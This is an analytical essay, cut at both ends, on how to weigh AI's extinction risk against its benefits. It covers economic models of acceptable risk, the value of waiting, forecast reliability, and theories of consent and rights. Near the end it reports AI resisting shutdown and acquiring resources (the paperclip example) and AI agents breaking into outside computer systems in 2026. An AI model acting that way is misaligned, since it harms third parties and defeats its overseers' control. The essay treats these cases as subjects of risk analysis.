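Infinite wealth adds little to well-being when γ is 2 or 3. At γ = 2, it raises yearly well-being only from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that increase.

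Longer lives make far more difference, because in this model a person's second century is worth as much as her first. Jones describes reductions in mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. A rough calculation shows where the high figures come from. After allowing for births, he discounts the future by 1 per cent a year in addition to mortality. The total value of a constant level of well-being is therefore 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years' worth, without the AI, and 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years' worth, with it. For that improvement alone, the planner would accept a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

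The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on a medical forecast, and most experts expect much less than Jones assumes. In mid-2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* predicted that American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5 per cent, with only a one-in-ten chance of 10 per cent or more. Using these forecasts in Jones's formula, with 2 per cent growth as the alternative, lowers the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 29 per cent to about 9 per cent. Even 9 per cent is too high, because the formula assumes that all the benefits begin immediately. A superintelligence might achieve more than these experts expect, but anyone who relies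 on that possibility has to argue for it.

Jones also mentions that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies, since each person's chance of dying is the same. In many people's view, this limitation makes the planner too tolerant of risk.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Models in which a planner can only accept or reject AI leave out the option of spending money to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger from AI is spread over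 two decades, Jones thinks spending 5 per cent of GDP every year could be justified, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

The pandemic comparison is a weaker argument than the calculation, because a country may spend heavily in an emergency and be wrong to do so. The calculation can also help judge restrictions. If slowing development cost 1 per cent of GDP a year and reduced the danger as much as spending the same amount on safety research, the planner should be equally willing to pay for either.

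### The value of waiting

Delay can also be worthwhile because people may learn how dangerous a technology is before they commit themselves to it. Consider an invented technology with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If society adopts it now, it brings 10 units of benefit in the first period whether or not it is dangerous. In the second period it brings another 10 if it is safe, but does 80 units of damage if it is not, and by then nobody can get rid of it. The expected value of adopting now is

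10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 11.

Suppose instead that society waits for one period, finds out whether the technology is dangerous, and adopts it only if it is safe. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 10, or 9, so adopting now is slightly better.

Now suppose the technology improves quickly, so that its benefit in the second period is 30 instead of 10. A more capable system can also do more harm, so let the damage triple too, to 240. Adopting now is worth 10 + 27 − 24, or 13, while waiting is worth 27. Society should therefore wait, though it had reason to adopt the less capable technology at once. A government that compared adopting now only with never adopting would see a gain of 13 and go ahead, missing the larger gain from waiting.

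This result holds only if the damage is irreversible. If society could safely abandon the technology after the first period, adopting now would be worth 37. The result also requires that people learn something while they wait. In the example of the fast-improving technology, waiting is better only if it gives them more than about a 42 per cent chance of discovering the danger. If they discover nothing and adopt the technology anyway, waiting is worth 3.

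Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a model of a whole economy. A new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The planner becomes more confident with each year without a disaster, so she introduces the technology slowly at first and faster later.

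In their illustration, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. The planner's estimate falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up, and the yearly damage in each would be between one and five times its output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the planner should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, the planner should take almost 60.

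Faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities. Faster improvement also makes future benefits larger relative to present ones, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total. But if the damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

Private companies bear only part of the damage the technology causes, so Acemoglu and Lensman expect them to adopt it too quickly and sometimes in the wrong places. They suggest that spreading disinformation with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They propose taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, holding companies liable after harm occurs works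 better than restricting them in advance. Liability is much less useful against extinction, because no one would be alive to bring a claim.

The model fits hospitals deciding whether to adopt an AI system better than it fits laboratories deciding whether to build one. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology, arguing that people can recognise many misuses early. This is plausible for disinformation, but less so for loss of control if Bostrom is right that researchers will learn fastest once they have the system to study. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could teach people how to use a technology safely, or could increase the danger. Keeping a system off the market while researchers study it would preserve much of the value of waiting, provided the system can't escape. A ban on the research itself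 might prevent the learning that makes a delay worthwhile.

### Counting future people

All these calculations change if we include people who may live in the distant future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The estimate assumes that the supercluster has about 10^13 stars and that 10 billion people could live around each. This seems to be an overwhelming argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

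Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion for anyone who wants to maximise the total well-being of present and future people. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a minute fraction of what humanity could achieve, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, 1 per cent of it is 10 million years, so Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a 100-year halt to AI research would be justified if it raised the probability of humanity's survival by one in ten million.

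The argument supports delay but not a permanent ban. A civilisation that gave up advanced technology forever might lose most of its potential, which also counts as an existential catastrophe. The delay must also reduce total risk, not only the risk from AI.

Bostrom's answer also depends on giving people in the distant future full weight. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, delaying all future benefits by a year reduces their present value by about 1 per cent, so avoiding one percentage point of extinction risk justifies only about one year of delay. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because suffering seems just as bad if it happens later. But a government that discounts even slightly will get an answer millions of times smaller than Bostrom's.

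Jones finds that caring more about the future can make people willing to accept a greater risk of extinction from AI. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, lowering the discount rate reduces the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1 per cent to 3.1, as Bostrom's argument implies. If AI also halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the limit from 30 per cent to 91. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow permanently faster. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian who does not discount would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction to achieve it.

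The apparent conflict with Bostrom arises because Jones's planner must accept the risk now or lose the longer lives forever. If she could wait for safer AI and get the same benefit later, caring about the future would favour waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk is as low as possible.

Calculations like Bostrom's face the same objection as Pascal's wager, because they let tiny probabilities decide everything. If one chance in ten million justifies a century's delay, someone can always invent a scenario in which the delay has one chance in five million of causing a permanent dictatorship. The decision then depends on which figure is more accurate, and nobody can tell. This is a good reason not to act on minute probabilities that are guesses. However large the stakes, the objection has little force against someone who thinks the danger from AI is 5 or 10 per cent,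 because a restriction might then reduce the risk by whole percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the appeal to future generations. They consider it too demanding, because it implies that people should make extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk. They also think the appeal is unnecessary, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's spending calculation supports this last point.

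### How reliable are the probabilities?

The spending calculation still depends on an estimate of the risk, and informed people disagree widely about it. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent.

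More recent estimates are no closer together, partly because they are answers to different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if progress by 2030 is rapid, and a 2 per cent chance if it is slow. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that the Anthropic safety researcher's estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

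The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI to provide such a record. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones happen, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and the experts in the tournament mostly offered the same kind of speculation as anyone else.

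Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary events is almost no evidence of skill with very rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. Someone who puts a one-in-a-million danger at one in a hundred could therefore have an excellent reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk run high because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it.

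Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it owes those it restricts a better justification than a guess. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development and recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. In later work they call for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. Better computer security and backup systems for hospitals would be examples. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that optimists and pessimists alike have reason to build governments' capacity to regulate AI now, since the chance to do so may pass.

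Much of this is persuasive. Nobody should treat a figure of 10 per cent as a measurement, even if it is the average of many guesses. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. As a reader of their essay pointed out, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful if nobody can estimate the danger. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk is high. Resilience does poorly by that standard, because a society cannot recover from extinction.

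Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that people who reject the numbers still rely on unstated estimates. If restrictions would increase the risk, she asks, by how much? An official deciding whether to allow a project faces the same difficulty. If the official accepts Jones's model with 10 per cent growth, γ = 2 and no gain in longevity, allowing the project makes sense only if she thinks the risk is below 4.9 per cent. The public still faces the risk if she refuses to name a figure. She could follow a rule that needs no probabilities, such as maximin, but she would then have to defend that rule and the sacrifices it involves.

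Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a government needs a stronger justification for coercing people than for leaving them alone. The liberal presumption of liberty supports this reply, though less firmly when the activity may kill people who never agreed to it. But the reply concerns who has to produce the evidence, and the official still has to judge how dangerous the project is.

Estimates can also be useful when their exact level is doubtful. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that its users' combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 45 per cent in late January. It reached 70 per cent on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction, since the Ukraine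 forecasters had earlier wars and troop movements to learn from. But it suggests regulators should pay attention when careful people sharply raise their estimates.

Some decisions depend less than others on which risk estimate is right. If we accept the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and spread it evenly over the years to 2100, the yearly risk is about 0.005 per cent. At $10 million a life, removing that risk would be worth roughly $500 a year for each American. Removing only a tenth of it would be worth about $50 a person, or some $17 billion a year for the whole country. Even the low estimate therefore justifies substantial spending on safety. At that estimate, Jones's planner would go ahead with AI in every case in his table. With γ = 2 and no gain in longevity, she would also go ahead at the median expert's 3 per cent, but would refuse at 12 per cent.

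## Consent, rights and who bears the risk

The planner in Jones's model decides on everyone's behalf how large a chance of extinction to accept, without asking the people who might die. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult without her permission, even if the operation is very likely to succeed, and Häggström thinks AI companies have a similar duty to the rest of us.

Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives as it approaches a bridge that has begun to open for a ship. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would say no. He compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, and sees three reasons for Altman to show more restraint than the driver: nobody has reliable odds for the AI model, the stakes are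 vastly greater, and Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of his fellow human beings, whereas the driver asks the passengers.

AI's higher stakes support his argument less clearly, because its possible benefits are also much greater than five minutes. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1 per cent chance of death reduces life expectancy by almost five months, so the jump would be foolish even if consent didn't matter. To see what consent adds, suppose the jump is worth the risk for one passenger, who is having a heart attack and whose chance of survival would rise from 50 to 90 per cent. If he clearly refuses, the driver wrongs him by jumping anyway. If he agrees, the healthy passengers may still object to risking their lives for his. AI is more like this taxi than like surgery, because people who want the gamble can't take it without exposing everyone else to the risk.

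### Everyone's permission

Informed consent in medicine gives each patient a veto over her own treatment. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Häggström discusses, argues that this doesn't transfer to large engineering projects, because a single refusal could stop a power station if everyone at risk had a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a motorist would then need permission from everyone in town, and calls the result "a society of stalemates". Without a veto, people who object still bear the risk, and Hansson thinks it wrong to speak of informed consent when a procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". If all but one person in a million agreed to the launch of an AI system, 8,000 people would still refuse.

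Giving everyone a veto over launching AI assumes that stopping needs nobody's permission. Patients who hope AI will help find a cure never agreed to a ban. If they could veto one, neither course could go ahead, so requiring universal consent would paralyse decisions just as the strong precautionary principle does.

In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) argues that consent is still the most promising way to justify a central decision that puts many people at risk. Since it is impossible to get actual consent from so many people, he turns to what a reasonable person would agree to. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing the rules of their society before they know what position they will hold in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone and concluded they would maximise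 expected well-being.

These two imagined agreements raise the dispute between maximin and expected value again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether they help with real risks, because we are uncertain about what a technology will do, not about who we are. The doubt is stronger for extinction, since everyone would die whatever their position. An imagined agreement is also not actual permission, and the taxi driver could hardly defend himself by saying that a reasonable passenger would have agreed.

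### Consent by vote

Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would amount to a ban, and proposes democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaign and voters understand the subject, and in 2025 he thought neither condition was met. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He thinks people deserve a say even if nobody dies, because successful AI would still upend the labour market and transform society.

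We settle many public risks by voting, and people accept speed limits they voted against. But voters can repeal a speed limit that turns out badly, whereas extinction would be irreversible. If 60 per cent of humanity agreed to a launch, 3.2 billion people would not have agreed. Most of the leading companies are American, and a US election would cover at most about 4 per cent of the world's population. Since no institution can hold a world vote, Häggström's condition would work as a ban for a long time, though not necessarily forever.

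Real consent would also require giving the public some say in what the options are. In a referendum between building superintelligence now and never building it, someone who would accept it after ten more years of safety research could not vote for that.

Häggström believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, already wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He relies on press reports about American opinion in 2023 and British opinion in 2025. In the American report, most respondents did not want AI smarter than humans. The British report was about stricter rules than the government was offering, and someone can want those and still want superintelligence. Both reports are older than the break-ins of July 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

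Small changes in a question's wording could greatly affect people's answers. The same person might say no to "Should companies build AI that could escape human control?" and also to "Should governments delay AI that could cure cancer?" A fairer question would include both possibilities, the specific restriction and its length, and whether other countries would follow it.

Polls are better at showing that consent is missing than at predicting what an informed public would decide. If most people say they oppose superintelligence, its developers can't claim to have their consent. But respondents answer in a few minutes, usually without having studied the subject, and might change their minds after a serious campaign. For the same reason, a favourable poll would not give companies permission to go ahead. The Future of Life Institute's statement made strong public support a condition for ending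 a ban on superintelligence, so somebody would have to decide what counts as support.

### A right against risk

People who never consented to a risk may have a right against it. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The chamber is empty, and the man feels no fear and suffers no harm. He has still been wronged, and a bystander would have been justified in using force to protect him. This suggests that we have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed. But making toast also exposes the neighbours to a minute risk of a fatal fire, and they have no right against that risk.

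Smith raises two objections to the obvious solution, which is to say that the right covers only high risks. First, the roulette player could pick a revolver at random from a large set in which only one is loaded. If the set is large enough, the risk is lower than the risk from making toast, but he is still not permitted to pull the trigger. Second, suppose a man can dump toxic waste either in a pond, with a one in a thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one in a million chance of harming each of a million people. If the threshold lies between those two figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's right, yet dumping in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming somebody.

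AI adds a further difficulty, because a right that depends only on the size of each person's risk cannot distinguish independent risks to individuals from a single risk to everyone. Suppose one technology gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of death, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all. Each person's risk is the same in both cases. The first technology will almost certainly kill several thousand people, while the second will probably kill nobody but could end humanity.

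The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that every imposed risk infringes a right, but thinks that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. For example, if I will die without a drug and you have plenty, I may take some of yours without asking. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override, since wanting toast would be enough to override one. The objection has less force in the case of AI, whose supporters hope to save lives. On McCarthy's view, a company that endangers everyone would need strong reasons, which we would have to weigh against the risk.

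McCarthy suggests that roulette is worse than making toast because the player intends to impose the risk. Smith replies with the example of a man with a broken toaster who plays roulette on someone because a third party has offered him toast for it. He doesn't want to endanger anyone, but he is hardly better than a player who does. Similarly, AI developers can't be excused just because they don't want to endanger people. It also matters what they hope to gain and how much risk they accept for it.

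The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another answer, that everyone has a right against being put at risk but others may override it as part of a fair exchange. Drivers may put each other at risk, for example, because the risk is mutual and they all gain from a society with cars. AI developers have no such exchange with a farmer in Malawi, who exposes them to no comparable danger. They could make the arrangement fairer only by ensuring that he shares in the benefits, for instance through medicines he can afford. They would then owe him access to those benefits as a condition of putting him at risk.

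### When nobody is left to compensate

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks why we ever prohibit harmful acts instead of allowing them whenever the victims receive full compensation. By full compensation he means a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. He also asks why we don't prohibit every act that infringes someone's rights without her prior consent.

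Nozick defends strong individual rights, but he allows some infringements without consent if the victims receive due compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that consent becomes necessary where compensation is impossible or extremely difficult, as it is for killing. He would also prohibit acts that people fear even when they know they will be compensated. For example, most people would still be afraid if they learned that a stranger might break their arm next month and then compensate them in full.

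A company can pay the family of someone killed in an ordinary accident, but extinction would leave no family, no court and no company. Nozick also considers paying everyone who undergoes a risk, whether or not the harm occurs, and for AI this payment would have to come in advance. Jones's figures imply a payment of $100,000 a person for a 1 per cent risk of death, or $800 trillion for the whole world. Even a tenth of that is far beyond any company's means. Developers might reply that cures for disease would be payment in kind, but people would receive the cures only if the gamble succeeded.

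Nozick's theory therefore seems to require everyone's consent to AI that might kill them, which again gives each person a veto. He saw that rights theories have trouble with small risks, and asked how likely a rights violation must be before imposing the risk is itself a violation. Counting only risks above some level of expected harm would not fit his tradition, in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. His theory gives a clear answer if the chance of extinction is one in ten, but not if it is one in a billion.

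Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety may owe compensation to those they restrict. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might never have hurt anyone and who loses a great deal if he can't drive. Nozick limits this duty to activities that most people do and that are important in their lives. It would not cover a factory owner whose neighbours stop him from using a dangerous process. Training a frontier model is more like running the factory than like driving, so AI companies would probably have no claim to compensation for a ban.

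### Judging the gamble before and after

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a theory based on rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up. If killing Bob would spare ten million people a slight discomfort, his complaint outweighs theirs because losing his life is worse than the discomfort any one of them would feel. This appeals to people who think expected-value calculations justify sacrificing a few for the convenience of many.

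Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by what happens to them afterwards (ex post). Endörfer gives the example of air travel. Ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling debris. The ex ante view permits flying because each of them can complain only of a tiny risk, which matters less than what a traveller would lose if flying were banned. But about ten of them will be injured. Under the ex post view, the complaint of a man who loses an arm counts in full, so flying is wrong unless he receives enough compensation.

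Compensation creates a problem for the ex ante view. If $500,000 would make up for the injury, paying that amount to each victim is worth 50 cents beforehand to everyone under the flight paths. The ex ante view so far gives no reason to prefer this to giving everyone 50 cents and the victims nothing more, an implication Endörfer calls callous.

The following application of contractualism to a launch of superintelligence is this report's own. Suppose the launch has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each of us Bostrom's 1,400 years of life, compared with 40 years without it. The launch then raises everyone's life expectancy from 40 years to 1,330. If length of life is all that matters, nobody can reasonably reject the gamble. The same would be true at a 90 per cent risk, because everyone's life expectancy would still rise to 140 years. Few people would accept that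 conclusion. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) argues on other grounds that the view has implications most contractualists would find very hard to accept.

If people can also wait for a safer launch, their interests conflict, as they did for the old woman with 8 years left and the young one with 60. With a risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, an immediate launch gives both a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 13 years would lower the old woman's to 247 and raise the young one's to 996. The old woman would therefore lose 453 years by waiting, and the young one would lose 296 by launching now. Contractualists compare individual complaints one at a time, so they would favour launching now even if there were a million young people for every old one. A contractualist could reply that losing most of an ordinary life is worse than missing part of a very long one. That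 seems right, but it means that life expectancy is the wrong measure of people's complaints.

The ex post view is harder to apply. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) describes it as counting each outcome at its full value, however improbable. Everyone could then object to the launch because it might kill them. But a patient who would die of cancer without AI could object just as seriously to a ban. Endörfer discusses a similar conflict over ambulances, which may kill pedestrians by speeding but save more patients. When people on both sides have equally serious complaints, some contractualists choose the option that saves more people. We would then be comparing expected deaths again, much as Fried suspected would happen to theories that try to avoid weighing.

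Endörfer counts complaints in full only when it is almost certain that somebody will suffer the harm, as it is under the flight paths. But a 5 per cent risk of extinction leaves a 95 per cent chance that the launch kills nobody, so he would allow contractualists to discount the complaints. His view could therefore justify grounding aircraft to prevent about ten uncompensated injuries, yet treat 400 million expected deaths more leniently because they would all happen together or not at all. He designed it for routine activities, and this result is a good reason not to extend it to extinction.

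In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. On this view, people could complain about spending years under the threat of extinction even if extinction never happened.

Neither view gives much weight to people who would never be born. Zameska compares two acts that each have a one-in-six chance of killing someone. One is firing a six-chamber revolver with one loaded chamber at a person, and the other is destroying a box that may contain a person. Zameska thinks we should destroy the box, because contractualists owe a justification to actual people and the box may be empty. If AI kills everyone now alive, the generations that would have followed will never exist, so they have no complaint. Someone who fears extinction mainly for the sake of those generations needs a different theory.

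Contractualists have a better way to express Häggström's complaint about consent. Endörfer says it would be wrong to shoot at people's legs and then pay for their injuries, however generous the payment, because people can reject some conduct as unfair or as a threat to their autonomy, apart from any harm it does. Someone could likewise object to a company deciding whether to gamble with her life, even if the gamble favoured her. This objection supports giving her a say, but it does not show that the gamble must never happen.

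### Patients who would die waiting

If killing someone is an injustice and failing to cure him is only a misfortune, a harm from AI counts for more than a benefit of the same size. Douglas considers a similar argument about enhancement. A drug that makes a soldier more effective in an unjust war contributes to unjust killing, whereas a society that forgoes the economic gains from enhancement arguably wrongs nobody. If justice overrides other moral considerations and counts only against enhancement, the case against enhancement looks very strong.

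Douglas replies that enhancement may also prevent or correct injustice. Authorities in several jurisdictions already use hormone-suppressing drugs to reduce reoffending by sex offenders, although the evidence that they work is inconclusive. Future drugs might reduce impulsive violence in other people. He also imagines a racist government that denied a minority an education. Its successor offers the victims adult teaching and, because teaching alone can't repair the damage, a drug that helps them learn. If the teaching helps to correct the injustice, so does the drug.

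An opponent might say that a government actively contributes to injustice by supporting enhancement, but merely allows injustice by refusing to support it. Douglas replies that prohibition is the more active step. He adds that most liberal democracies already restrict performance-enhancing drugs in sport and allow cosmetic surgery, so a general policy for or against enhancement would change some existing rules.

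Parts of this reply carry over to AI, though applying it to AI is this report's own analysis. An AI lawyer might help free an innocent prisoner, and an AI doctor might treat villagers whose government unjustly left them without a clinic. But weaker systems could do much of this work, so these examples are a better argument against banning all AI research than against banning superintelligence. Governments already restrict some uses of AI and allow others. The presumption of liberty carries over less well, since AI may endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

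Patients who would die waiting for treatments that AI might help develop have a stronger complaint against a government that bans AI development than against one that merely refuses to pay for research. Holding back a drowning man's rescuer for no good reason seems worse than not helping him, and close to killing him. But if the rescuer's boat would probably run over other swimmers, a bystander may be right to stop it, and the drowning man cannot demand that those swimmers die for him. Patients can likewise demand that a government not block their rescue without a good reason. The government should be able to show that a ban is necessary and lasts no longer than it must, and it has reason to fund safer research into the same diseases.

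McCarthy's case of the borrowed drug supports the same conclusion, that need can justify taking property more easily than it can justify risking another person's life. A dying man may take a drug he needs from someone who has plenty, but far fewer people would let him take it if the owner then had a 5 per cent chance of dying.

Even if imposing a harm is worse than withholding a benefit, we have to decide how much worse. Let *p* be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and count a year of life lost to the launch *m* times as heavily as a year gained from it. On Bostrom's figures, people lose 40 years if the launch fails and gain 1,360 if it succeeds. If they can only launch now or never, launching is worthwhile as long as

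*m* × *p* × 40 < (1 − *p*) × 1,360.

If a successful launch added 1,360 years of life, the harms would outweigh the benefits only if *m* exceeded about 646 at a 5 per cent risk, or 34 at a 50 per cent risk. If it added only 20 years, the thresholds would be 9.5 and 0.5. Someone who counts imposed harms ten times as heavily as lost benefits would therefore reject a 5 per cent risk for 20 more years but accept it for 1,360. If she still objects to taking that risk for 1,360 years, her reason may be that humanity could end, or that she was not asked for her consent.

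## Whether AI harms differ in kind from enhancement harms

Someone who rejects a gamble on AI however favourable the odds may believe that AI could cause a different kind of harm from those people ordinarily weigh against benefits. We can apply the arguments about human enhancement to AI by changing the figures if AI harms are merely larger than those of enhancement, but some of those arguments fail if the harms differ in kind.

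A difference in kind changes which moral rules apply. Suppose ten patients in one hospital die of an infection, and ten in another die because a nurse poisoned them. The loss of life is the same, but the nurse has committed murder, and the fact that her hospital saves more patients than most would not excuse her. If the infection killed a hundred patients instead of ten, the hospital would have a much stronger reason to prevent it, but the same kind of reason. We can therefore test a suspected difference between AI and enhancement by holding the number of victims, the severity of the harm and its probability fixed, and asking whether the difference still affects what people may do or who is responsible for the harm.

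### Douglas's five harms, applied to AI

Douglas did not write about AI, so applying his list to it is original analysis. AI poses the same danger of deliberate harmful use as enhancement does, but to a greater degree. A drug that keeps a pilot awake helps someone who already has years of training and a commanding officer, whereas an AI model may supply some of the training. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites a drug company's research into whether AI could help create poisons similar to the nerve agent VX, and takes it as a sign that such tools lower the technical barriers to making weapons. The same rules still apply, though, because killing someone with a model's help is still murder.

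AI can also put people at a competitive disadvantage on a larger scale. An athlete on steroids beats a few rivals, but a company can sell a translation model to every publisher. When Jane, the student who can't afford the textbook, takes a drug and overtakes her classmates, her gain partly makes up for their losses and may even correct an unfairness. When a model replaces a translator, it gains nothing that matters morally unless it has interests of its own. Publishers and readers still benefit from cheaper translations, but those benefits don't go to a rival with an equally good claim to the work.

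The pressure to keep up with other users is milder with AI than with enhancement in one respect. A parent who feels she has to give her child memory drugs must let them act on his brain, while a translator who feels she has to use a language model only has to change how she works. A government would violate workers' right to refuse medical treatment if it forced them to take a drug, but not if it required them to use certain software. This difference in kind makes AI the less objectionable technology. But AI also puts pressure on companies and armies, which may hand decisions to machines because their rivals have done so.

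Enhancement might weaken the sympathy that keeps people from harming each other, whereas an AI system may never have had such sympathy.

Douglas's last harm changes the most when applied to AI. He suggested that greatly enhanced people might acquire the right to set up institutions in which the rest of us could take no effective part. A machine without moral status has no such right, but it could still exclude us by running institutions that nobody else understood. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we should not want to live under even a kind superintelligence, because its power to interfere in our choices as it pleased would dominate us and so make us less free. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. That is plausible if it made our lives much better. But such a machine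 would have taken over our politics without any right to do so, which is in one way worse than what Douglas imagined.

### What is new about AI

In Douglas's examples, a person does the harm or a government orders it, whereas an AI system can do harm that nobody wanted. Kasirzadeh explains the usual reasoning for this with two theses that Bostrom made prominent. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with good or bad final goals, so a system does not become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different goals will often seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone, without malice, so that nobody can switch it off. The 2026 incidents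 in which AI agents entered outside organisations' computer systems are evidence that AI can harm third parties without any human intending it.

We can also usually count on people to have sympathy, which a machine might lack. Even Douglas's ruthless businessman grew up among other people, and an enhanced person would start with a human brain. A machine would not necessarily be cruel, since it would have no childhood resentments and developers can train it to refuse harmful requests. But developers have to use training to produce the sympathy that most people acquire by growing up, and they cannot yet be sure that the training will still work as the system becomes more capable.

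A company can also copy a model. Suppose that 1,000 enhanced people each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of becoming dangerous. On average, one of them will, and the 999 others, who have similar abilities, can stop that person. Suppose instead that a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of a hidden flaw that would make it dangerous. The expected number of dangerous agents is still one, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none of the copies is dangerous and a 0.1 per cent chance that all of them are. In practice the copies may behave somewhat differently because they receive different instructions, but they are far more alike than any 1,000 people.

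Another difference is that enhancement improves a person's own abilities, as when a drug improves someone's memory, whereas training an AI model does not. The model's users can do more than before, as people can with a library, but only while the company gives them access.

The worst outcome of advanced AI would kill everyone, whereas most harms of enhancement leave people alive who can object and repair some of the damage. This distinction is doubtful, however, because two leading writers on enhancement believe that enhancement could also kill everyone.

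### Enhancement and ultimate harm

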